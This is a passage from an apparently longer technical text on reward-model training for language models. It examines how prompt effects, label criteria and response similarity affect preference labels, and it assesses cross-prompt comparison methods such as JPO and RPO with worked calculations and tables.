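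### Ranking responses without the prompt

Matching removes the effect of what two responses share but leaves every difference between them, relevant or not, including length. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, the models wrote longer summaries than the human-written ones. Controlling for length reduced people's preference for the models' summaries by about 5 percentage points, although people still preferred the largest model's summaries about 65% of the time.

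Same-prompt pairs prevent a reward model from predicting the winner from the prompt alone, but it may still be able to predict the winner from the responses alone. Suppose the prompt asks which planet is closest to the sun, the responses are "Mercury" and "Venus", and the label favors "Mercury". A reward model can fit this label by scoring "Mercury" higher whatever the question is. Training would penalize this only if the same two responses also appeared under a question like "Which planet is the hottest?", where "Venus" is correct. That rarely happens, since most pairs of responses appear only once.

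Mao and colleagues tested for this by swapping prompts. They used QRM-Llama3-8B, a publicly available reward model, and pairs from two of its training datasets. For each pair they calculated the score gap between the chosen and rejected responses, first under the correct prompt and then under prompts drawn at random from the same dataset. The gaps under the wrong prompts still centered on their original values.

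Most of these swapped prompts presumably had nothing to do with the responses. Both responses would then be useless as answers, so the gap between them should be much smaller. Some gap could be legitimate, because garbled text is worse than clear text under any prompt, but such faults seem very unlikely to account for nearly all of it. However, the test used only one reward model, and the swapped pairs were unlike anything in its training data. The test also can't detect prompt offsets, because they cancel out of every gap.

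To reduce the problem, Mao and colleagues split each gap into a prompt-free part, which depends only on the two responses, and a prompt-related part. Write $\Delta r(x,y_1,y_2)$ for the gap under prompt $x$. The prompt-free part is the number $d$ for which

$$\text{average over prompts of}\;\;\sigma\big(\Delta r(x,y_1,y_2)-d\big)=\tfrac12$$

After subtracting $d$, the reward model favors neither response on average across prompts. The left side falls as $d$ rises, so bisection can find the right value. Averaging probabilities instead of raw gaps keeps one prompt with a very large gap from dominating the result.

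In the "Mercury" and "Venus" example, suppose the two questions have equal weight. If a reward model scores "Mercury" 3 points higher than "Venus" on the distance question and 1 point higher on the heat question, $d$ is 2, so most of the 3-point gap on the distance question is prompt-free. If it scores "Mercury" 3 points higher on the distance question but 3 points lower on the heat question, $d$ is 0, and the whole gap depends on the prompt.

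During training, Mao and colleagues calculate $d$ for each sampled pair, with positive values favoring the chosen response. They update the reward model on pairs where $d$ is small or negative and return the others to the pool. When $d$ is large, the model scores the chosen response higher regardless of the prompt, and training further on that pair could strengthen this tendency.

On RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model gives the better of two responses a higher score, this raised accuracy from 72% to 82% for reward models built on Llama-3-8B and from 66% to 75% for those built on Mistral-7B. An earlier method called RRM, which adds deliberately mismatched prompts and responses to the training data, reached 77% and 70%, respectively.

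In a smaller experiment, Mao and colleagues took half of the SHP data and added a copy of each pair with the label reversed and a new sentence in the prompt. The sentence asked for the shortest possible response if the original winner was longer, and otherwise for the longest possible. The same two responses now had opposite labels under different prompts, so a reward model that ignored the prompt could not fit both. With ordinary training, RewardBench accuracy fell from 52.0% without the copies to 46.4% with them. Mao and colleagues' method brought it back to 51.6%. The reward model had only a billion parameters, and guessing would score 50%, so it is unclear whether adding the copies would also lower a larger model's accuracy.

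Higher benchmark accuracy is only indirect evidence that a reward model uses the prompt, since accuracy could also rise because the model relies less on length. Repeating the swapping test on the new reward models, with both related and unrelated prompts, would give more direct evidence.

### When the labeling criterion depends on the prompt

Matching prompts also doesn't help if annotators apply different criteria to different kinds of prompts. One part of HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset from Anthropic, contains ordinary requests for help, and its labels favor the more helpful response. Another part contains prompts meant to provoke harmful output, and its labels favor the more harmless response. Every comparison is a same-prompt pair, but the dataset has no labels for which response to a harmful request was more helpful, or which response to an ordinary request was more harmless.

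Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how much this matters, using a version of HH-RLHF to which other researchers had added synthetic labels so that every pair had a label for both criteria. From it they built six training sets of 30,000 labels, half for each criterion, and varied the share ρ of labels whose criterion matched the prompt type. At ρ = 0.5 the criterion is independent of prompt type, and at ρ = 1 prompt type determines the criterion, as in the original dataset. The reward models received the criterion as an input but not the prompt type.

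The table gives their accuracy on new pairs. A pair is "mismatched" if it is judged by the criterion the original dataset did not use for that type of prompt.

| Share matching, ρ | Mismatched pairs, basic model | Mismatched pairs, adversarial model | Matching pairs, basic model | Matching pairs, adversarial model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.0% | 63.7% | 60.9% | 66.3% |
| 0.6 | 59.6% | 63.0% | 61.3% | 67.3% |
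| 0.7 | 58.4% | 62.3% | 62.5% | 67.6% |
| 0.8 | 56.7% | 61.3% | 63.7% | 67.9% |
| 0.9 | 55.9% | 58.9% | 64.2% | 68.4% |
| 1.0 | 54.9% | 53.5% | 64.1% | 68.4% |

The basic model is a small neural network that takes the criterion as an extra input. The adversarial model calculates a separate score for each criterion from a shared summary of the prompt and response. Training penalizes that summary if a second network can predict the criterion from it, which discourages the reward model from inferring the criterion from the type of prompt.

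As ρ rises, both models get better on the matching pairs and worse on the mismatched ones. A developer who tested only on data collected in the usual way would see an improvement. At ρ = 1, the adversarial model does no better on mismatched pairs than the basic one. But raising the share of mismatched labels from zero to 20% gives the adversarial model about three quarters of the improvement it gets from raising it to 50%.

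The size of these effects may not carry over to other systems. The extra labels were synthetic, and the researchers trained small networks on outputs from Llama-3-8B without adjusting the language model itself. Overall accuracy was low even under the best conditions. The direction of the effects still makes sense, because a reward model trained without any examples of harmful requests judged for helpfulness must extrapolate to score them.

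Outside an experiment, people usually don't record the criterion behind each judgment. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts who ask about specialized topics and prefer detailed, technical responses. If the same people write the prompts and judge the responses, a reward model may learn that specialized questions deserve technical answers, even when a patient asks one. Randomly assigning some prompts to other annotators would show whether preferences depend on who is judging. Lambert raises a similar question because people may reward flattering answers to their own prompts, but notes that it is hard to separate writing prompts from judging responses when a conversation has to continue in real time.

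Two qualities of a response can also be hard to separate because they usually occur together. In another experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar generated labels from a formula that weighted truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters. As they raised the correlation between the two in the training data from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on similar new pairs fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%. On pairs where one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better, it fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. The two responses in each pair already answered the same prompt, so a developer who wants to separate the two qualities also has to choose responses that differ in one but not the other.

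### Responses that barely differ

Two responses sampled from the same language model are often almost equal in quality, which gives annotators little basis for preferring one. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators could not declare a tie, but their verdicts averaged roughly zero on 22% of the tasks. Wang and colleagues excluded these from the training data, along with another 10% on which annotators disagreed widely, leaving 7,118 pairs. Agreement between annotators rose from 0.49 to 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, although discarding disagreements should raise it.

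Shen and colleagues tested how much near-identical responses hurt the reward model. They measured the similarity of the responses in each pair by converting each response into a list of numbers that represents its content, and found many more similar pairs in HH-RLHF than in UltraFeedback. They then trained reward models either on pairs below a similarity threshold or on the same number of random pairs. Training on the less similar pairs often helped a reward model with 350 million parameters, but made little difference for those with a billion or more.

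One reason may be that similar wording doesn't mean similar quality. Two solutions to an equation can differ by a single minus sign, and if only one is correct, annotators will easily choose it. Such a pair isolates the error for the reward model to learn from. Pairs of nearly equal quality are the ones to avoid, and similarity of content identifies them only roughly.

Weak labels may also do less damage than expected. When Shen and colleagues reversed 30% of the labels, reward models kept 79% to 95% of their original accuracy, depending on the dataset and model. The noise mainly pushed their predictions toward 50% instead of reversing them. But these errors were random, whereas labels on near-identical responses could share a bias, for example if annotators who see no difference in content choose the longer response.

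A developer can get more contrast by sampling from several models, as Stiennon and colleagues did, but the responses may then differ in ways that reveal which model wrote them. If one model is usually better and also uses more bullet points, the reward model may learn to reward bullet points. Lambert also advises collecting preference data on responses from the model in training or closely related models, which limits which models a developer can sample from. Some researchers look for contrast in responses to other prompts instead.

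## The case for comparing across prompts

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, recommend pairing responses to different prompts because their scores usually differ more than those of responses to the same prompt. They describe the idea as a "why not" observation. If no theorem requires two responses to share a prompt, a developer can draw pairs from the whole dataset. The paper is the conference version of the 2024 work on Bradley-Terry models.

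Cross-prompt pairs are also much easier to get. A developer with one response to each of 40,000 prompts has no same-prompt pairs but almost 800 million cross-prompt pairs. Bansal and colleagues point out that this could help with languages such as Kalamang, where a second response to the same request may be hard to collect. The 800 million pairs reuse the same 40,000 responses, so they contain much less information than their number suggests, but the developer can choose which pairs to pay for.

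### Wider gaps and more accurate labels

In an appendix, Sun and colleagues prove the result mentioned earlier, that randomly drawn cross-prompt labels match the order of the total scores at least as often as same-prompt labels do. Besides the conditions already given, they assume that accuracy rises more and more slowly as the gap widens, and that the symmetric, single-peaked curve of scores has the same shape for every prompt, though its center and width can differ.

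The first step of the proof covers two prompts with the same average score. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 on one prompt and 3 on the other, the gap between two responses to the same prompt has a standard deviation of 1.41 or 4.24, which averages 2.83. The gap between one response from each prompt has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1^2+3^2}$, or 3.16. Accuracy rises more slowly as gaps widen, so the mixture of narrow and wide same-prompt gaps gives lower accuracy than gaps of the average width would. Cross-prompt gaps are wider than that average, so annotators are more accurate on them. The second step lets the prompts' average scores differ, which moves the average cross-prompt gap away from zero and makes annotators more accurate still.

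In the first step of their proof, Sun and colleagues treat the difference between two scores as having the same distribution shape as a single score, only √2 times wider. That is true of the bell curve but not of the other shapes their theorem allows. The result probably holds for many of those shapes too, but the proof doesn't establish it.

They also calculate the accuracy of annotators who pick the higher-scoring response with probability σ(β × gap), where β measures the annotator's skill. With β = 1 and a variance of 1 among the responses to a prompt, they give 67.5%, but their formula gives 72.5%. They seem to have forgotten that the difference between two independent scores has twice the variance of one score, because they print 72.5% for a variance of 2. Corrected, their examples range from about 73% to 88%, not from 67% to 84%. The correction doesn't affect the theorem, and it better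 fits their experiments, in which simulated annotators with β = 1 labeled 72% of pairs correctly in one dataset and 70% in the other.

### Which score the labels match

"Annotation quality" in this theorem means agreement with the total score, $m+q$. A developer who wants the best response to a given prompt needs labels that agree with $q$. To compare these two kinds of agreement, we can keep β = 1 and a variance of 1 within prompts, and set the variance of the prompt effect to 1 as well.

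The total gap $T$ in a cross-prompt pair then has a variance of 4. Half of that variance comes from the prompts, so for a given $T$ the quality difference follows a bell curve centered on $T/2$ with a standard deviation of 1. The first response is better for its prompt with probability $\Phi(T/2)$, where Φ is the cumulative bell curve, and the annotator picks it with probability $\sigma(T)$. The label agrees with the quality difference with probability

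$$\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(T)\,\Phi(T/2)+(1-\sigma(T))(1-\Phi(T/2))\big]\approx 68.1\%$$

The table gives this figure along with the results for other kinds of pairs.

| Kind of pair | Label matches total score | Label matches quality difference |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| Similar prompts (prompt effects correlated at 0.75) | 74.2% | 71.1% |
| Random prompts | 77.8% | 68.1% |
| Random prompts, prompt effect with variance 3 | 82.8% | 64.0% |

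As the prompts differ more, the labels match the total score better (first column) but match quality worse (second column). The theorem is correct about the total score, which may be what matters for pooled selection, but quality is what matters for best-of-n.

The loss in the second column is moderate, and a developer could make up for it with more labels. The number needed depends on what the reward model is learning. The information calculation in the section on reward models treated each pair's gap as a separate unknown, which favored small gaps. In practice, a reward model learns weights that many pairs share. Suppose each correct step in a proof adds $w$ points to its score, with $w = 1$. If two proofs differ by $\Delta$ correct steps and the better one wins with probability $p$, a label on the pair gives information $\Delta^2 p(1-p)$ about $w$.

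| Score gap | Better response wins | Information about the gap | Information about the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.235 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 0.42 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.076 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 0.17 |

The most informative gap for learning the weight is about 2.4 points. Two random responses to one prompt differ by only 1.1 points on average in this example, so wider gaps would help. This supports the recommendation of Sun and colleagues, but it also shows the limits of their advice to compare responses that are close in reward, since pairs can be too close as well as too far apart.

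The effect of the extra width depends on its source. Δ grows if the responses differ by more correct steps, but not if one prompt is easier. A difference in difficulty usually makes the outcome more predictable, which lowers $p(1-p)$. Sometimes, though, the prompt effect cancels most of a large quality difference and makes the outcome less predictable. When all the variances are 1, these effects nearly balance. About 1.2 cross-prompt labels then provide as much information as one same-prompt label about how much quality counts, if the reward model can predict from the prompts how their effects compare. If it can't, about 1.3 are needed. Both numbers are far below the 5.2 in the easy/hard example, where the prompts differed more and every same-prompt pair contained a careful and a sloppy response.

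When prompts differ moderately and the annotator is consistent, confounding does little harm, so cross-prompt pairs need only a small advantage in some other respect to be better than same-prompt pairs.

### Best-of-500 with simulated annotators

Sun and colleagues tested cross-prompt pairs with six language models: Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and a fine-tuned version of each. They took prompts from the Helpful and Harmless parts of Anthropic's dataset and sampled responses from each model. They used the scores from an existing public reward model, which they call the golden reward model, as the true scores. As in the theory, simulated annotators chose the higher-scoring response with probability σ(β × score gap).

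In the main comparison, the researchers collected 40,000 labels with β = 1. Each label compared two random responses to one prompt in the same-prompt version, and two prompt-response pairs drawn at random from the same data in the cross-prompt version. They trained new reward models on each set of labels and used them to choose the best of 500 responses to each of roughly 2,300 test prompts. They then used the golden reward model to measure how much the chosen responses improved on the language model's usual output.

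Cross-prompt labels gave better results on both datasets, and Sun and colleagues call the improvements substantial. They repeated each run with five random seeds. In the 2024 version of the paper, they also found an advantage for cross-prompt labels on two more datasets, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback.

Best-of-500 is a demanding test of the confounding objection because it chooses among responses to the same prompt, so knowing which prompts are easy doesn't help. The gains must come from ranking those responses better.

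Sun and colleagues suspected that the advantage of cross-prompt labels came from variety, and they tested this by changing which responses entered the pairs. They sampled ten responses to each prompt, scored them with the golden reward model, and kept either the two middle-ranked responses (the "similar" version) or the best and the worst (the "diversified" version). With similar responses, same-prompt labels often failed to produce a useful reward model, while cross-prompt labels still worked well. With diversified responses, cross-prompt labels had a smaller advantage but did no evident harm. Across all the setups, cross-prompt labels helped most where the same-prompt score gaps were smallest.

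These results fit a simple calculation. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the two middle-ranked responses out of ten differ by 0.25 points on average, and an annotator with β = 1 picks the better one 56% of the time. The best and worst responses differ by 3.1 points on average, and the same annotator picks the better one about 94% of the time.

But the similar version also puts same-prompt pairs at a disadvantage, because the responses in them have adjacent ranks. Two middle-ranked responses to different prompts differ in quality by 0.46 points on average, nearly twice as much as the two responses in a same-prompt pair. Even with a prompt effect of variance 1, a cross-prompt label from this pool carries about twice as much information about quality as a same-prompt label. The large advantage of cross-prompt pairs here is therefore weak evidence about ordinary pairs,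 which aren't selected for having adjacent ranks.

Sun and colleagues reply that the similar version is realistic, because they found that the average score gap between random same-prompt pairs was close to that between middle-ranked pairs. This is surprising because, with bell-shaped scores, random pairs should differ by 1.1 points on average, more than four times as much as the middle-ranked pairs, though still much less than the best and worst responses. The two averages could be closer if the responses fell into two groups, such as refusals and answers, because the two middle-ranked responses would sometimes come from different groups.

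They also remark that a developer can't build the diversified pairs without already having a reward model. That is an obstacle for the first round of training, but many developers have a reward model from an earlier round or can download one. They could sample ten responses and ask annotators to compare the ones it scores highest and lowest. The annotators would read no more than they would with random pairs. The risk is that the responses the old reward model scores highest share a flaw it can't detect, although fresh labels could help the new model learn to detect it.

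### Possible reasons for the gains

The calculation above predicts a small disadvantage for random cross-prompt pairs when the prompt effect and response quality vary equally, but Sun and colleagues found a clear advantage. The published experiments don't distinguish between several possible explanations.

Part of the prompt effect may consist of faults in the responses. Suppose a language model repeats itself in 99% of its responses to half of the prompts, and in 1% of its responses to the rest. Two responses to the same prompt differ in repetition only about 2% of the time, so 40,000 same-prompt labels include roughly 800 that could train a reward model to penalize it. Two responses to random prompts differ half the time, so the same number of labels includes about 20,000 that could. Penalizing repetition is useful in best-of-500 sampling because, even on the prompts where 99% of responses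 repeat themselves, a sample of 500 almost always includes at least one that doesn't.

In this example, the affected prompts have a low $m$ because the responses to them are repetitive. Same-prompt pairs cancel $m$, and with it most of the evidence that repetition is bad. This is probably the best argument for cross-prompt pairs, and it doesn't depend on label accuracy. The argument fails when the prompts themselves cause the low scores, as in the earlier example of caveats in responses to hard questions. From cross-prompt labels alone, a reward model can distinguish the two cases only if it recognizes which prompts are hard. The 800 same-prompt labels about repetition don't have this problem, which is a reason to collect both kinds.

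The advantage of comparing across prompts may also depend on the small reward models that Sun and colleagues used. They used Gemma 2B to convert each prompt and response together into a fixed list of numbers, then trained only a three-layer network or a set of decision trees on those numbers. Two responses to one prompt may produce nearly identical lists, because much of the text is the same, and a small model may struggle to learn from the remaining differences. Training the whole language model as a reward model allows those numbers to change, so the advantage might shrink. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, removing pairs of similar responses helped mainly the smallest reward model, which is consistent with this explanation.

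A third explanation applies only to the classifiers that Sun and colleagues trained in addition to the Bradley-Terry model. These classifiers look at one response at a time and predict whether it won its comparison, and the predicted log-odds of winning serve as the score. In random cross-prompt pairs, every response faces opponents from the same pool, so a higher total score always means a higher chance of winning. In same-prompt pairs, the opponents depend on the prompt. A careful response to the hard prompt, with a score of 0, usually wins, while a sloppy response to the easy prompt, with a score of 1, usually loses. To predict these results, the classifier has to infer how good the usual response to each prompt is. This can't explain the gains for the Bradley-Terry reward models, where the prompt effect cancels.

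Another experiment could narrow this down. Sun and colleagues had ten responses to each training prompt, so they could score them all with the golden reward model and subtract each prompt's average score before the simulated annotator compared two responses. If cross-prompt labels kept their advantage, it would have to come from the wider variety of comparisons. If the advantage disappeared, the prompt averages must have contained useful information, as in the repetition example.

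### What changes with human annotators

The simulated annotators made random errors, but they all used the same scale, because a golden reward model gives each response one score regardless of what it is compared with. In the terms used earlier, every label had $k=0$. Such consistent labels meet the main condition for learning the right order within each prompt, even without a correction for difficulty.

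People may not meet that condition, because how much they allow for difficulty can depend on the response or on which prompts are paired. The experiments by Sun and colleagues don't test for this, and adding more random noise to the labels wouldn't either. The same golden reward model also scored the final choices, so the results show how well the new reward models matched its scores, not whether people would prefer the chosen responses.

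When people provide the labels, a cross-prompt label may cost more than a same-prompt one because the annotator has to read two prompts. If a Reddit post has 300 words and each summary has 30, an annotator reads 360 words to compare two summaries of one post, but 660 to compare summaries of two such posts. If cost is proportional to reading time, 40,000 same-prompt labels cost as much as about 22,000 cross-prompt ones. With ten-word questions and 200-word responses, the totals are 410 and 420 words, so the costs are nearly equal.

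A more convincing test would have people label both kinds of pairs for the same total payment and then have other people judge the responses that each reward model selects. It should also include same-prompt pairs chosen for contrast. Otherwise, an advantage for cross-prompt labels could reflect a poor choice of same-prompt pairs.

### Joint Preference Optimization

Bansal and colleagues trained a language model, Mistral-7B, directly on preferences, without a reward model. Their method, Joint Preference Optimization (JPO), adapts DPO to pairs of responses to different prompts. Responses from the model trained with JPO beat the dataset's reference responses more often than those from the model trained with DPO, by 5.2 percentage points for summaries and 3.3 points for replies to requests. For the replies, JPO also outperformed KTO, a method that learns from responses individually marked as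 good or bad, by 3.5 points.

These gains come from changing both the labels and the training method. JPO can learn from same-prompt and cross-prompt labels, while DPO uses only same-prompt labels, so the comparison doesn't show how much an equal number of cross-prompt labels would help. GPT-3.5 also supplied most of the labels that Bansal and colleagues collected, and its labels, like those of the simulated annotators, may be more consistent than people's.

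The change in method deals with the $\beta\log Z(x)$ terms that DPO leaves out when the prompts differ. JPO uses the joint probability of the prompt and the response, which adds a second term to DPO's score:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}$$

Here $\pi(x)$ is the probability that the language model assigns to the prompt. The second term is the same for every response to $x$, so it works like a prompt offset. When both responses answer the same prompt, the term cancels and JPO reduces to DPO. When the prompts differ, the term can absorb the prompt effect during training.

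In the earlier example, β = 1 and the easy and hard prompts differ by 3 points. DPO without the $Z$ terms favored the careful response too strongly on the hard prompt and too weakly on the easy one. Training with JPO can raise the probability of the easy prompt's text by a factor of about 4.5 and lower that of the hard prompt's text by the same factor. The ratio between these changes is about 20, or $e^3$, so the second term supplies exactly the missing 3 points. The model can then give the careful response 88% of the time on both prompts, as it should.

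Bansal and colleagues describe the term as a correction factor. As a side effect, the model learns to assign higher probability to prompts that tend to win comparisons. That may not matter much in a chatbot, where users write the prompts, but the same parameters determine the probabilities of prompts and responses, so a change meant for one could affect the other. Training on the same cross-prompt labels with and without the term would show how much it contributes.

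### Relative Preference Optimization

Yin and colleagues use cross-prompt pairs without collecting any cross-prompt labels. Their method, Relative Preference Optimization (RPO), starts with same-prompt pairs and arranges each training batch in a grid called a contrast matrix, with preferred responses as rows and rejected responses as columns. A batch of four prompts gives 16 comparisons. DPO uses the four on the diagonal, where both responses answer the same prompt. RPO also uses the other 12, and assumes that the preferred response to one prompt is better than the rejected response to the other.

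With equal weights, this assumption keeps the labels from favoring easy prompts. Each prompt supplies one preferred and one rejected response, and both appear in the same number of comparisons, so no prompt wins more often than another. RPO always labels the careful response to the hard prompt as better than the sloppy response to the easy one, although annotators who ignore difficulty would agree only 27% of the time.

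The drawback is that many of the assumed labels may be wrong. The calculation in the section on annotators implies that, even when the prompts are equally easy, a direct comparison would contradict 17% of these labels if the annotators were perfect and 34% if they were right 75% of the time.

Yin and colleagues expect comparisons across prompts to be most useful when the prompts are related. Their example pairs a request to explain photosynthesis with one to describe the importance of sunlight for plant growth. A bad answer to the second is probably also a bad answer to the first, so the model can learn by contrasting it with a good answer to the first. The model would learn little about explaining photosynthesis from a bad answer to an unrelated prompt, such as a request for a chili recipe.

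They therefore weight each comparison by how similar the prompts are. A separate language model converts each prompt into a list of numbers, and the distance $d$ between two lists measures how different the prompts are. The weight is proportional to $e^{-d/\tau}$, where $\tau$ controls how quickly it falls with distance, and is scaled so that each row's weights sum to one. Suppose a preferred response is compared with three rejected ones, from its own prompt ($d=0$), a related prompt ($d=0.3$) and an unrelated one ($d=0.9$).

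| τ | Own prompt | Related prompt | Unrelated prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 32% | 10% |
| Very large | 33% | 33% | 33% |

With a small τ, RPO is almost the same as DPO. With a very large τ, it weights every comparison equally, which Yin and colleagues also tried as a separate option. In a third option, the developer sets the total weight of the same-prompt comparisons and divides the remaining weight equally among the others.

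Because the weight multiplies the score gap inside the logistic function rather than the loss, it protects against unrelated prompts less than the table suggests. With τ = 0.5 and all gaps at zero, the unrelated comparison's gradient is about a sixth the size of the same-prompt one's. Once each gap has reached 3 points, the same-prompt gradient has mostly vanished because the model already predicts that outcome with confidence. The unrelated comparison's gap counts as only 0.3 points, so its predicted probability is still near even, and its gradient is almost half the size of the same-prompt one's. Weighting the loss instead would keep the ratio at a sixth when the gaps are equal.

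Yin and colleagues tested RPO on dialogue and summarization with two Llama 2 models and Mistral-7B. They report that it outperformed DPO, KTO and another related method, and that weighting by prompt similarity improved the results. When RPO and DPO train on the same paired data, they use the same labels, so extra annotation can't explain RPO's advantage.

Sun and colleagues, by contrast, drew prompts at random and still saw gains. The two findings are compatible because the methods differ. Sun and colleagues' simulated annotator compared the actual scores of both responses, and their reward models could represent one prompt as easier than another. RPO has no label for a cross-prompt pair, so it assumes one, and it drops the $Z$ terms that would account for a difference between the prompts. Similar prompts make the assumed label more plausible and may make the missing terms smaller.

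Similarity matters most when the data contain no same-prompt pairs. RPO can also use separate collections of good and bad responses, such as responses users marked thumbs up or thumbs down. These collections are not balanced across prompts. If careful and sloppy responses are equally common on the easy and hard prompts in the running example, 73% of the thumbs up go to responses to easy prompts and 81% of the thumbs down go to responses to hard ones. If responses are then paired at random across the two collections, 59% of pairs have a good response to an easy prompt and a bad response to a hard one, while only 5% have a good response to a hard prompt and a bad response to an easy one. Weighting by similarity reduces this imbalance only if the similarity measure separates easy prompts from hard ones.

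## Measuring the prompt effect and deciding whether to remove it

Weighting pairs by similarity or balancing them between easy and hard prompts helps only if the developer can tell which prompts are hard. Before trying either, she can check whether the prompts affect her labels.

### Predicting the winner from the prompts alone

The simplest check is to train a classifier to predict which side won each cross-prompt pair from the two prompts alone, then test it on pairs whose prompts were not in the training data. If its accuracy reaches 65%, the labels depend partly on something identifiable from the prompts.

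A score near 50% is less informative, because a classifier may not recognize a hard prompt. For example, the two requests about sums of powers in an earlier section look almost the same, but one of them took mathematicians centuries to solve.

The test prompts have to be new because a classifier can memorize which prompts won. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran a similar check on reward models, predicting each prompt's average score from a numerical summary of its text. Their predictor appeared to explain 38% to 53% of the variance on the prompts used to fit it, but it explained only 7% to 31% on new prompts. Hasanaliyev and colleagues' predictor did better, but they averaged over 32 responses per prompt instead of two. An average of two varies more with which responses happen to be sampled, and a predictor that uses only the prompt can't explain that random variation.

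Scoring one fixed reply under every prompt doesn't isolate a reward model's prompt offset, because the score also depends on how well the reply fits each prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried this method with a reply that thanks the user and promises to help, which is passable after a greeting but useless when the user asks for a proof. The correlation between the reply's scores and the prompts' average scores ranged from −0.30 to 0.40, depending on the reward model.

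### The between-prompt share in real ratings

When each prompt has several scored responses, the developer can estimate the between-prompt share $p$ without a classifier. Let $B$ be the variance of the prompts' average scores, $W$ the variance among responses to the same prompt, and $n$ the number of responses per prompt. The averages vary partly by chance, so one first subtracts $W/n$:

$$p=\frac{B-W/n}{B-W/n+W}$$

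Without the correction, a dataset with two responses per prompt and no prompt effect would appear to have a share of one third. The corrected estimate can be slightly below zero.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated the share for human ratings and for reward models on HelpSteer and its successor HelpSteer2, two datasets in which annotators rated the helpfulness of responses from 0 to 4.

| Source of the scores | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
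|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | 0.26 | −0.01 |
| Six main reward models | 0.45 to 0.65 | 0.34 to 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a judge | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 as a judge | 0.55 | 0.50 |

The human figures differ, and small sample size doesn't explain the low HelpSteer2 figure, since the share was also only 0.02 on more than 10,000 training prompts. The rating procedure may explain the difference. HelpSteer's ratings are independent, with one annotator per response, while HelpSteer2's annotators rated responses in sequence. An annotator who has just given one response a 3 may rate the next one relative to it, which would remove most of the prompt effect.

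The ratings for other qualities fit this explanation fairly well. Verbosity had a share of 0.46 on HelpSteer's training data and zero on HelpSteer2's, as if HelpSteer2's annotators judged length against the neighboring response. Complexity had a share above 0.6 on both, so HelpSteer2's annotators still noticed some differences between prompts. But the datasets also differ in their annotators and in the models that wrote the responses, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski say they cannot separate these causes.

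The reward models can have higher shares than the human raters without exaggerating differences between prompts, because disagreement among raters increases the denominator of the human share. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski rescaled each model's scores to predict the ratings as well as possible. On HelpSteer, the rescaled scores had a between-prompt variance of 0.09 to 0.16 squared rating points, less than the 0.22 in the human ratings. On HelpSteer2, the models had 0.13 to 0.19 and the humans about zero, so there the models' scores did contain differences between prompts that the ratings lack.

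### From a share to a label

With $p=0.26$, the arcsine formula from the section on labels gives

$$\frac12+\frac{\arcsin\sqrt{0.74}}{\pi}\approx 83\%$$

If annotators chose between HelpSteer responses by comparing the ratings they would have given, about 83% of cross-prompt labels would favor the response that was better for its prompt. Someone who knew only the prompt effects would guess 67% of these labels correctly.

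The 83% figure is based on counting all the variation among ratings of one prompt's responses as real differences in quality, but some of it is rater noise. Correcting for this noise gives prompt shares between 0.32 and 0.55, depending on how reliable the raters are assumed to be. The formula then gives 81% for a share of 0.32 and 73% for 0.55. At a share of 0.55, a label is a slightly better guide to the prompts than to the responses.

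The same calculation applies to labels from a reward model, such as the simulated annotators of Sun and colleagues. Suppose prompts account for 45% to 65% of the variance in the reward model's scores, and the response with the higher score is always preferred. Then the cross-prompt labels agree with the response-quality part of the scores 77% of the time at the low end of that range and 70% at the high end.

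For people, though, separate ratings are only a proxy for a direct comparison. An annotator who rates one response at a time might give a 4 to anything that is as good as the prompt allows, which already corrects for difficulty. When she sees that response beside an answer to an easier prompt, she might forget the correction and pick the one with fewer mistakes. Seeing both prompts could instead remind her that one was harder and lead her to correct more. A five-point scale also hides differences she would notice in a direct choice, and the formula assumes normal distributions. Collecting ratings and cross-prompt choices for the same responses would show whether the ratings predict the choices.

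### Scoring a response under another prompt

A third check works on any reward model and needs no labels. The developer scores a response with its own prompt, then scores it again with a different prompt. The average drop in score over many random swaps measures how much the reward model's score depends on whether a response fits its prompt. Prompt offsets cancel out in this average because each prompt is equally likely to be the original or the replacement.

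For the six main reward models on HelpSteer2, the average drop in score was 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations of the original scores. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored each response under its own prompt and four random ones, it scored highest under its own prompt 88% to 99% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

Mao and colleagues found that the gap between a chosen and a rejected response hardly changed under the wrong prompt. This is compatible with the drop in scores, because both responses can lose 3 points and keep the same gap. But the newer data suggest that the gap is not always so stable. For five of the six models, random wrong prompts weakened the association between rating gaps and score gaps on HelpSteer2 by about two thirds or more. Only the Tulu 3 reward model kept most of the association. Mao and colleagues tested a single reward model on the pairs it was trained on,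 which may explain the difference.

One version of the swap replaces every prompt with the same instruction, such as "Please respond." On HelpSteer2, the six models' between-prompt shares were still 0.44 to 0.59 under the fixed instruction, about as high as before. Responses to the same original prompt share a topic, a format and often a length, and a reward model that rewards or penalizes those features will give them similar scores whatever prompt it is given.

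However, these are not the same differences as before. On HelpSteer, the prompts' average scores correlated with their average human ratings at 0.40 to 0.58 under the real prompts and at −0.03 to 0.15 under the fixed instruction. Two reward models can therefore have equal shares even if one gives higher average scores to prompts that get helpful answers and the other to prompts that get bulleted lists. The share also doesn't show whether the differences come from training or from constants added to the scores. Adding a suitable constant to each prompt's scores can give the share any value from zero to just under one without changing any comparison between responses to the same prompt.

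### Estimating the effect in unmatched data

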